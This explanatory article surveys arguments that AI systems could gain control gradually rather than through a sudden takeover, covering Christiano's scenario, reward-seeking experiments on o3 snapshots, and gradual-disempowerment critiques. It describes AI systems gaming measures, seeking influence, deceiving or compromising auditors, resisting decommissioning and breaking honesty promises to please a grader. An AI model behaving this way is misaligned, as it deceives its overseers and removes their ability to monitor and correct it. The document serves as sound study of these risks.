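# Gradual accumulation of influence by AI systems as an alternative to a decisive takeover

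## What does the AI catastrophe argument need, and what would gradual influence replace?

Gradual accumulation of influence is a proposed way that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could come to control humanity's future without first defeating humanity. People would give the systems work, then decisions, then authority, one role at a time, until people no longer made the most important choices. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, usually discuss it as an alternative to an older story in which one very capable system quickly seizes control. Both stories serve as the same step in the longer argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

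### The classical argument

Katja Grace set out a short version of the AI catastrophe argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) to examine its weaknesses. Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence and arguments about the future of AI, and she based her version on her reading and many conversations. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Grace uses "superhuman AI" to mean systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her outline has three steps.

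Step I is the claim that any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it will push towards some outcome rather than only answer when asked. Such systems are commercially valuable because a customer can give them an objective and let them work out the strategy. Training may also produce them unintentionally. And a system whose goals are slightly inconsistent may have reason to resolve the inconsistencies, which would make it more strongly goal-directed.

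Step II is that the outcomes these systems aim at will be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody has a reliable way to make a machine pursue what people want, and proponents of the argument think that a goal slightly different from what people want can be almost as bad as a very different one. Bad goals can also be useful for a time. In Grace's example, an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue earns the company money until it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Even a developer who had found a good goal would not know how to give it to a system, since machine learning may produce a different goal from the one the developers trained for.

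Step III is that a set of such systems, on the scale likely to occur, could take control of the future from humans. Grace gives two supports for this step, at least one of which must hold. The first is that AI could cause rapid destruction. It might become overwhelmingly good at designing technology or scheming, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, or it might need to be only a little cleverer than people to think of something highly destructive. The second is that superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources, which it could get more easily than people can because it is far more intelligent.

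Step III needs only one of its two supports, so it could still hold because of gradual influence even if a critic proved that no AI could overpower the world in a week. But gradual influence does not support steps I and II. Someone who doubts that AI systems will have terrible goals has no new reason to worry just because those systems might gain power slowly.

A more ambitious version tries to do without those steps. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list, includes an argument called "loss of control via inferiority". In this argument, AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them and humans lose control of the future. A future that humans do not control will probably be bad for them. None of these steps is about the AI systems' goals. Gradual influence could therefore replace either the rapid takeover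 alone or most of the classical argument, and the two substitutions need different defences.

### The vocabulary

To take over rapidly, an AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, the level required depends on the surroundings, so technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, since a ruler perhaps has to be safe from every present and future attack. On the decisive route to catastrophe, AI overpowers humanity in a short, identifiable seizure of control. The gradual route has no such seizure, and AI systems instead gain influence,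 or people grant it to them, in steps until the systems control the future.

Influence here means the ability to affect what happens, whether through money, office, advice, technical control or force. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, even if it is not hostile. For example, a hospital scheduling system is misaligned if it keeps beds full because its training rewarded high occupancy, when the hospital wanted patients to get well and go home.

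Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to steer outcomes. It is relative if people lose only their share of influence, and absolute if they can no longer secure their basic interests. This distinction answers part of Grace's complaint that "control" and "power" are vague words, and that the argument seems to treat control as zero-sum when it isn't. A firm that hires a good accountant gives her influence over its money, and controls that money better because of her work. If AI systems make nine-tenths of the decisions in an economy where people are richer and can still change whatever they dislike, the disempowerment is relative at most.

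An AI system that consistently pursues almost any goal has a reason to seek influence, because almost any outcome is easier to bring about with more money, energy or computing power. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and behaviour that keeps and expands a system's own influence, whatever its final goal, is called influence-seeking. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would suit both, but the two come into conflict when there isn't enough energy for both projects.

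Grace doubts that the tendency goes very far. She would like some good romance, and conquering the universe would in principle help, but it would take so much effort that she finds the idea laughable for this and nearly every other human goal. Similarly, a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time amassing resources for better chess. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point that nation-states can seek power without obliterating every competitor, and they consider the exact strength of convergence arguments still under investigation. Grace's objection seems stronger against a decisive takeover than against gradual influence. Accepting influence that people freely offer takes little effort, so a system whose goals would never justify a coup might still have reason to take a larger budget when a manager proposes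 one.

### Why researchers looked for a substitute

Early writing on AI catastrophe relied mostly on the decisive route, and there was little of it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at a London conference, Ben Garfinkel counted Bostrom's book, the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and a handful of shorter pieces. He described the disaster scenario that they tend to share. A single system makes a massive jump in capability, past every other system and every human. Researchers then give it some simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it pursues that goal single-handedly while its designers are unable to stop it.

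Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect the jump. He also thought the scenario reversed the usual order of events. Machine learning developers usually supply the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes more capable guided by it. If that holds for very advanced systems too, developers will have many chances over time to see what they are making.

Others also argued against a jump. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in a technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in February 2018, its researchers found no convincing argument that large discontinuities, which are extremely rare in technologies generally, were more likely in AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) They called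 the question open and noted that many thinkers disagreed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, stated the gradual view in a form that could be checked: the economy would double over some four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval. He expected weaker AI systems to have already transformed the world by the time a very powerful one appears.

Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three parts of Bostrom's case that depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The jump would let one system get far enough ahead of everyone else to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would also rule out solving misalignment by trial and error, and make likely a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. Without the jump, all three need some other explanation.

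In a summary posted beneath Adamczewski's piece, a reader observes that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI and the next. Smooth progress tends to keep that gap small, so the runners-up can obstruct an AI that tries to take control. A gradual loss of control depends instead on the gap between AI systems and people, which can grow very wide even if no AI leads the others.

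Those who rejected the jump but still expected trouble needed a different account of how it would arrive. According to Adamczewski, Christiano and Grace argue that human values will eventually fade from prominence unless people solve the alignment problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy. He found both of them noncommittal on whether this counted as an existential risk, and he found the newer arguments generally less detailed than the old ones. A year later, *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) described both routes, one in which a single AGI seizes the world through technological breakthroughs and another in which several misaligned AGIs gain influence until they are stronger than both humans and aligned AIs.

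An outsider may find this suspicious. Garfinkel had warned of "justification drift": if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for the interest change, somebody may be reasoning backwards from the conclusion. The warning fits the episode fairly well, but proponents changed their emphasis rather than inventing the idea after the fact. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* had already listed a gradual shift of power to AI as a separate route in 2016. It described a shift through ordinary automation, in which firms replace workers with machines to save money and improve quality. The remaining tasks are the ones that need flexibility, and as they become a larger part of the economy, the reward for building more general AI and turning control over to it goes up. AI Impacts traces support for the inferiority argument back further, to Christiano in 2014, the year *Superintelligence*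 appeared. This early history doesn't answer Adamczewski's complaint about the lack of detail.

### The gradual argument in five premises

Grace's second support is only two sentences long, and she shows that it establishes little on its own. Most of the outline still reads well with "corporation" in place of "superhuman AI". Corporations pursue goals that are not quite human goals, and each has far more intelligence at its disposal than any one person, so by the same reasoning they should gradually come to control the future. Corporations do cause real problems, but hardly anyone considers them existentially deadly. If AI is different, the argument has to include the difference. It also has to explain why people would not correct misaligned systems while those systems are still weak. The summary of Adamczewski's piece raises this question against every version of the argument without a jump.

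The argument needs five premises to fill those gaps. This list is a reconstruction, as none of the writers above sets out the argument this way. The examples come from an imagined case about bank lending.

1. The delegation premise: people give AI systems a growing share of consequential roles. Banks, for instance, let AI systems decide which businesses get loans, because the systems spot bad debtors better than loan officers do.
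2. The retention premise: the influence so gained serves the systems' ends, or ends nobody chose, and does not return to owners, users and voters. The lending systems begin to steer credit towards firms that other AI systems run, which no shareholder, customer or regulator asked for or profits from.
3. The correlation premise: the systems' departures from human interests add up, through coordination, common causes or shared incentives, instead of cancelling out. Most banks license their lending system from the same two developers, so credit tilts the same way everywhere.
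4. The irreversibility premise: people do not take the influence back before they lose the ability to do so. When a parliament finally orders a return to human lending, the loan officers are long gone and the firms that would go under are the ones running the power grid.
5. The severity premise: the resulting loss of influence is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Farms and housebuilders that serve people can no longer borrow at any price, and no government is able to change that.

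The argument fails if any one of its premises fails. If five premises each looked 80 per cent likely and were independent, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five held. But these premises are not really independent. A system that seeks influence will also try to keep what it gains, which makes both retention and irreversibility more likely.

Steps I and II of Grace's outline mainly support the retention premise, since a system with its own goals has a use for influence. The words "or ends nobody chose" allow for the version without goals. The corporate comparison and the ordinary facts of ownership are also strongest as objections to retention. Grace expects that people will own AI systems and pay them no wages, in which case the owners get the proceeds of the systems' work. AI Impacts lists two objections to the inferiority argument that also apply to retention. The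 first is that people already use software far better than themselves at particular decisions without losing power to it. The second is that people could monitor how trustworthy AI systems are and make them compete for customers, much as they do with companies.

### Weaker AI, or more risk?

Arguments for a second route to catastrophe can support two different claims. The first is that AI too weak to conquer the world might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that catastrophe is more likely than it would be if a sudden seizure of power were the only danger. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) lowers the threshold for catastrophe to a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to endanger human society but not to rule it. This bears directly on only the first claim.

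Whether a gradual route lowers the capability AI would need to cause a catastrophe is a separate question from whether it raises the risk of one. If quite modest AI could gain influence gradually, but people nearly always noticed and took it back, the threshold would be lower and the risk would hardly change. If the gradual route needed AI just as capable as a decisive takeover does, but worked even where rival systems blocked a takeover, the risk would rise with no change in the threshold. The gradual route would add nothing to the total risk if people lost influence this way only in futures where some AI would have seized control anyway.

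In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) thought that the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely. Someone who holds this view and then becomes convinced that progress will be smooth should worry less than before, even if they accept that a gradual route to catastrophe is possible.

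## How could influence pass to AI systems one role at a time?

The first full account of the gradual route is Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay posted on LessWrong, an online forum used by AI safety researchers. Christiano thought failure would probably not come through a decisive takeover. He described a world in which AI improves over some years, companies and governments use it widely, and nobody has solved what he calls intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. He expected similar problems inside a single laboratory if progress were much faster. In the comments, he wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

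In Part I of the account, AI systems pursue the targets people train them on, which are poor stand-ins for what people want. In Part II, some of the systems seek influence.

### Part I: getting what people can measure

Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find what will persuade him. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Neither is much use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the advice succeeded. The helper has to understand what the advice does and why it should turn out well. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing wealth on paper and gaining actual control over resources.

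Easily measured goals already have an advantage over goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a program to improve a score, widens this gap because the computer can try far more strategies than people can. People now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects this to matter less and less as reasoning developed through trial and error gets better at achieving its goals.

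Christiano gives four cases, including companies and investors. Society uses profit to measure what companies do for their customers, which works tolerably well as long as selling people something useful is the best way to make money. A system that searches widely enough for ways to profit will also find manipulation, capture of regulators, extortion and theft, and Christiano expects most profit eventually to come from these. Investors may try to spend their proceeds on changing the world, but he expects them to end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have had an effect. They would still legally own the companies but lose most of the influence that ownership was meant to give them.

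Police forces reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security. Later they do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Something similar has happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. One year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. (Clarke took the figures from a podcast, so they are rough.) The fourth case is legislation, where lawmakers want to appear to solve problems, and eventually the easiest way to do so is to make the problems harder for people to see. This may be the worst of the four, since voters who can't see what is wrong won't ask anyone to fix the police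 or the companies either.

For a while, people repair the measures. If a city notices its police discouraging complaints, it can add a survey of crime victims to the score. If the survey answers also become suspiciously good, it can forbid officers to contact anyone who is due to take part. Each repair needs someone who understands how the last measure failed. Christiano argues that as the ways of gaming the measures multiply and become harder to follow, this work gets too difficult for human reasoning alone, so the city also has to use trial and error. It trains a second system to design the measures and has to score that system too, perhaps on how auditors rate its designs a year later, which takes a longer view but is still easy to measure.

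### Part II: why training might favour influence-seekers

Part I does not require any system to want influence. Part II begins with the observation that organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth already seek influence, and that influence-seekers tend to take over a large system unless something competes with them or suppresses them.

Machine learning could produce AI systems that seek influence even if their developers never reward influence-seeking. Training tries out a vast number of policies, which are rules for turning what the system observes into what it does, and keeps and refines the ones that score well. Suppose one policy for giving investment advice aims to give good advice, while another aims to gain influence and also gives good advice, because advisers who do badly lose their clients. Both score equally well, so training does not favor the first.

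A commenter, John Maxwell, objected with the example of a boat-racing program that had learned to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. If the program were seeking influence, he reasoned, it would finish the race to fool its supervisors. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system because selection favours it, rather than about a system that receives a goal and works out that influence would serve it. The second concern is instrumental convergence, a separate argument, though the two support each other.

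Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. A wide variety of goals could make a system seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are more common among possible policies. But training changes successful policies a little at a time rather than drawing them at random, so it may arrive at one that roughly does the right thing before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found this only partly reassuring. If the system later becomes sophisticated enough and its grasp of the goal is still imperfect, a slight increase in influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, gave a further reason for cautious optimism. Seeking influence may take more computation than simply doing the task, so developers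 might partly suppress it by penalising computation. Overall, Christiano thought influence-seeking would very plausibly appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

Testing may not catch an influence-seeking system that has survived training. Suppose a bank gives larger budgets to systems that behave honestly in trials. An honest system passes, but so does one that seeks a larger budget and behaves honestly to get it. A careless test can even favor the second system, because it aims directly at the bank's standard and may outscore an honest system that ignores the standard.

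Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking, such as auditing, "immune systems". An audit works only while the auditor understands something that the audited system doesn't. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the auditors will have to be AI systems too. Developers will train them in the same way, using scores that an influence-seeker would also earn. A system that can outthink its auditor can avoid detection, and it may be able to gain influence by compromising the auditor.

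In Christiano's account, influence-seeking AI systems at first gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for themselves and their owners, and they recommend sensible policies so that people consult them more widely. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a police system starts seizing resources and resists decommissioning when someone detects this. The account ends in a sudden breakdown from which people cannot recover, but by then the systems have already gained a great deal of influence through ordinary purchases and appointments.

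### One system in three roles

Gannet is an imaginary AI system that a supermarket chain uses to buy electricity. The chain's buyers used to check prices twice a day, but Gannet checks them every second and cuts the bill by a tenth. The chain lets it sign contracts up to a limit, then raises the limit because waiting for a manager's signature costs money. Gannet now has a budget, suppliers who depend on its orders, and better knowledge of the regional power market than any person.

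That knowledge gives Gannet a political role. The energy ministry has to rewrite its rules on what large users pay for the grid, and it has only eleven analysts. Gannet's forecasts have been the most accurate available for two years, so the ministry asks it for a draft. Officials change some of the draft and adopt the rest. The ministry has good reason to consult Gannet, but Gannet now has some say over the rules under which it and its competitors trade, and the ministry will probably start from a Gannet draft again next time.

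Gannet gets the technical role after a power cut. Engineers need several minutes to decide which users to disconnect during a fault, and the fault spreads while they decide. The grid operator therefore lets Gannet disconnect users immediately and explain afterwards. It also lets Gannet manage the meters, because the switching depends on their readings. The chain and the ministry could previously check Gannet's work against figures from other sources, but now those figures come from Gannet itself.

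Each of these decisions was better than the alternative at the time, and nobody ever had to decide whether one system should handle the contracts, the rules and the meters together. So far the case supports only the delegation premise, because the supermarkets still collect the savings and the ministry can still ask someone else. The events so far would also look the same whether Gannet belongs in Part I or Part II. If its developers scored it on reported savings, it may start to adjust the meters to raise that figure. If it seeks influence, it has a reason to keep the meters accurate for as long as its position depends on people's trust, so it could well have the better record.

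### Too vague, or too familiar?

Tobias Baumann, commenting on Christiano's essay, asked why powerful AI should make these problems worse than they already are. People already optimise for what is easy to measure, particularly in organisations. People and companies already seek influence, and others can usually keep them in check to some degree. Baumann considered the bias towards what is easy to measure a limitation of current machine learning that a generally intelligent system should be able to overcome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the essay described a future catastrophe or just current events.

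Christiano answered Baumann that "machine learning" largely means a few techniques that either try many things and do more of what works, or choose whatever a model predicts will work. Both kinds need some measure of what works. He agreed that AI need not always be better at easily measured goals, and said he was describing what was most likely to go wrong. Part I would therefore weaken if developers found methods that handled easily measured and hard-to-measure goals equally well, though Christiano thought that finding them would, in a real sense, require solving alignment. Maxwell suggested also trying many measurements and keeping the ones that generalise best. That might help, although somebody would still have to judge how well a measurement generalises.

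*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, another LessWrong post, objects on historical grounds. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which made a wide class of planning problems solvable. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the computer prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig had a powerful new optimiser and a bad measure of a good diet, but he came to no harm because he could see that the answers were absurd. His experience is a good reason not to assume that people will adopt whatever scores best. It is less relevant to Christiano's cases, where people would see a falling crime rate or a contented investor, just as they would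 if all were well.

Clarke focused on Part I of Christiano's argument because he found it the more nebulous half. He agreed that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue and that machine learning is especially good at pursuing them, so people will deploy systems that pursue measurable stand-ins and give them more and more influence. In the last step of the argument, pursuing the stand-ins no longer gets people what they care about, but by then they can't take the influence back. Clarke thought Christiano had not made clear why people would fail to stop the trend in time or how bad the resulting world would be. He proposed mechanisms to explain why people would fail to stop it, but left open how bad the outcome would be.

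He also partly answered Baumann's question by arguing that AI systems are harder to interpret than human institutions. Institutions have checks and balances, and outsiders can usually understand them at least somewhat, so people who tamper with a measure risk exposure, as eventually happened with CompStat. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment, arguing that machine learning systems are much more interpretable than human beings. Replacing one person with one system need not make anything more obscure, though replacing a whole institution with one system probably would. Another commenter replied that even a single replacement could matter, as it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Shah expected that AI systems would still be replacing individuals when people could prevent the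 failure. If he is right, handing over roles one at a time gives people some protection at first, but they lose it as the roles get larger.

When Richard Ngo later returned to Part II of Christiano's essay for its examples of influence-seeking systems, he found it "all very vague" and lowered his credence in the scenario. The essay describes automated systems going off the rails, but he could not tell what they would be doing, whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. Christiano had written in the essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. That is true, but Ngo was asking what conditions the scenario requires, and an argument can specify those without predicting particular events. Shah agreed that the essay was light on concrete details but still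 thought Part II was a good abstract description of what he was trying to avert. Ngo's questions are mostly about the breakdown, and the earlier claim about selection is definite enough to test.

### Tests of the selection argument

If Christiano is right about selection, training should sometimes produce a system that does the right thing because it scores well, and would do something else if that scored better. Researchers call such a system a reward-seeker. Ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a system that shares its developers' intentions, because the two behave identically whenever the scoring matches those intentions.

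Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way round this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same language model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards a certain behaviour and that someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The team then gave both copies the same task. The more the copies' behaviour differed in line with their beliefs about the grader, the more reward-seeking the model was. The team used training because a model that read these claims in a prompt might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

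They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts so that it makes similar ones more often. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but could complete its task by breaking that promise. A late snapshot broke it 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The team also ran 14 coding tests on style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Later snapshots again sided with the grader more, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties against each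 other and left out the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

These results may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model whose makers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Released models have also become less prone to a related fault, cheating to pass a check. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), the security startup Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent, while models from several other companies had rates of 10 per cent or more. The low rates are encouraging about cheating but are weaker evidence about motives,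 since a reward-seeker that recognised the scenarios as tests would also behave well in them.

Reward-seeking can spread even if nobody rewards it as such. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, has a general rule for this: training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection, and how likely the pattern was beforehand also affects the result. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) puts numbers on the idea with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

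change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*,

where *z* is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and *w* is the weight that training gives the attempt. Suppose one attempt in ten shows the trait, and those attempts get a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.0 because the trait happens to go with good work. The covariance is 0.018 and the average weight is 1.02, so the trait's frequency rises from 10 to nearly 12 per cent in one round. In a small simulation, traits that correlated with good work spread although the reward took no account of them, traits that correlated with bad work declined, and the equation tracked both very well. If no attempt shows the trait, the covariance is zero and selection has nothing to act on. This is close to Christiano's own reason for reassurance, that influence-seeking cannot benefit from selection before a system is sophisticated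 enough to do it and score well by doing it.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a broader framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and reinforcement learning methods. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader rewards is useful in both coding tests and negotiations, unlike a trick for passing one kind of coding test. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse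 enough. Developers who wanted one system to buy electricity, draft regulations and run a grid would presumably give it very varied training.

The evidence from these studies falls well short of what Part II describes. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect something else, such as its future influence. Their measure does not separate the two, and only the instrumental kind clearly fits Christiano's description. In the tests, the o3 snapshots could break a promise or choose a style of code, but they had no chance to gain a budget or an office. Selection in society also differs from selection in training, because customers, managers and voters choose between systems by many standards, and no single grader scores the result. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking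 AIs* sets out ways in which the pursuit of good scores might still lead to human disempowerment, though its author calls the analysis inherently speculative. A terminal reward-seeker in Gannet's place would want good savings figures, so it would have a use for the meters that produce them, but it might have no interest in the ministry's rules unless someone scored it on those too.

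## Could people lose control if no AI system seeks power?

Part II of Christiano's account requires AI systems that seek influence, and nobody knows how often training will produce them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of the future even if training never produces such systems.

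Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people can vote, sue or take their business elsewhere, and partly because these institutions have never been able to work without people. A factory needs workers who are healthy enough to work, and a government needs people to pay taxes, process forms and guard the border. Whoever is in charge therefore has a reason to keep most people alive, reasonably well educated and not too angry. If AI systems do all this work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears. People could still vote and sue, but they would have only those powers to keep institutions serving them.

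Suppose a city council cuts its tram drivers' pensions. The drivers strike, half the city can't get to work, and the council gives in within a week. Thirty years later, an AI system drives the trams, and the council cuts the pensions of all its former employees. The pensioners can march and vote, and they may even win, but the trams keep running, so the council can wait. Workers have lost the leverage of a strike, even though the AI system has only driven trams.

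### What governments and cultures need people for

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, called liberal democracy a historical aberration in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025). He argued that it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If so, governments granted rights partly in exchange for cooperation, and might stop granting them once they no longer needed that cooperation.

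The nearest precedent is the rentier state, whose government is funded largely by income such as oil sales and depends less on what its citizens earn. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have similarly little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. The precedent is only suggestive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although Norwegians also kept working and paying income tax, so their government still depended on their earnings.

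The second change is in how a government makes decisions. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, then have the systems write the laws, and eventually ask them what the law is. Other systems would apply it. People would keep formal sovereignty, but officials might come to see human decisions as slow or as a security risk, and try to limit them. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, if officials handed over decisions just to shorten queues for public services.

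Cultures evolve in a similar way, because some ideas, stories and habits spread from person to person better than others. Until now, this evolution has been limited because beliefs that leave their holders unproductive or dead tend to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. If machines do the work, a community can adopt beliefs that ruin its members without producing any less, and AI systems could keep spreading those beliefs after the members are gone. AI systems may also come to make most of the songs and news, provide much of the companionship, and pass ideas to one another. Duvenaud warned that a culture of this kind might drift in directions that are bad for people.

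### How losses in one domain speed losses in the others

People losing influence in one domain might try to use another to protect themselves, for instance by electing a parliament that reserves certain jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would keep working. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If these efforts succeed, the firms replace more people and have more to spend. The government increasingly depends on taxes from those firms, and the same technology gives it more influence over what citizens read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.

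A co-author of the paper later said that the most worrying version of this is one in which the idea of handing AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible, wins out. They found this more worrying than people failing to get a basic income.

Feedback of this kind can magnify gains as well as losses. If each change in one domain causes another half as large, an initial loss of ten points grows to twenty, and so does an initial gain of ten. Tom Davidson, a researcher who also works on how small groups could use AI to seize power, raised this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In a reply beneath it, he said *Gradual Disempowerment* had left him unsure why the three domains, which start out in reasonable shape, would not keep each other that way. The paper's argument therefore needs an initial push from outside the feedback loop, in which machines outcompete people at the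 work and the feedback then magnifies the loss. That is plausible, but losses grow without limit only if each one causes another at least as large, and neither side of the exchange estimated the size of these further losses.

### When damage accumulates instead of influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another slow route that requires no power-seeking AI, in which damage accumulates rather than influence. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the accumulative hypothesis. A series of smaller disruptions, none of them fatal, gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

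Her main example takes place in 2040. Fake media and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

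In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, many different AI systems cause local problems, whereas in a decisive takeover a single system causes all the damage. Each local problem spreads through only some parts of society, and the problems do the most harm where they overlap.

When Kasirzadeh's society collapses, neither people nor AI systems control it. Kulveit and colleagues instead fear a world in which people lose control while the trams still run and the economy may be growing quickly. The remedies differ too. Backup generators and paper records would help a city get through the blackout, but they wouldn't give the tram drivers back their ability to strike.

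The accumulative hypothesis therefore doesn't need the retention premise, because no AI system has to keep any influence. Its weak point is the claim that a collapse would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as a regional crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early warnings, though she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

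### Misalignment, or rule by a few?

Davidson spent a couple of days on the argument about institutions and called his notes very rough. He liked much of the argument, especially the point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, but he thought the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power. He reasoned that AI systems are misaligned if they fail to act in their owners' interests, and that the owners stay in control if the systems do act in those interests. He concluded that gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at two known risks, but not an important third risk.

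Davidson expected people to keep owning capital and receiving the income from it. In culture, AI systems might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to consume. He thought some would let AI exploit their weaknesses, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. He said this argument wasn't conclusive.

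He was most sceptical that people would lose control of the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they could all have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them that they were about to lose everything. He could not see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories would end up powerless. Competition might push them towards that outcome, but he thought such a small group could probably agree to hold back.

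Davidson did accept that governments might stop caring about citizens they no longer needed. He found the whole argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while those who own capital and control AI systems keep it. Nobody would have to plan this, since the few at the top would only have to let markets and cultural change continue.

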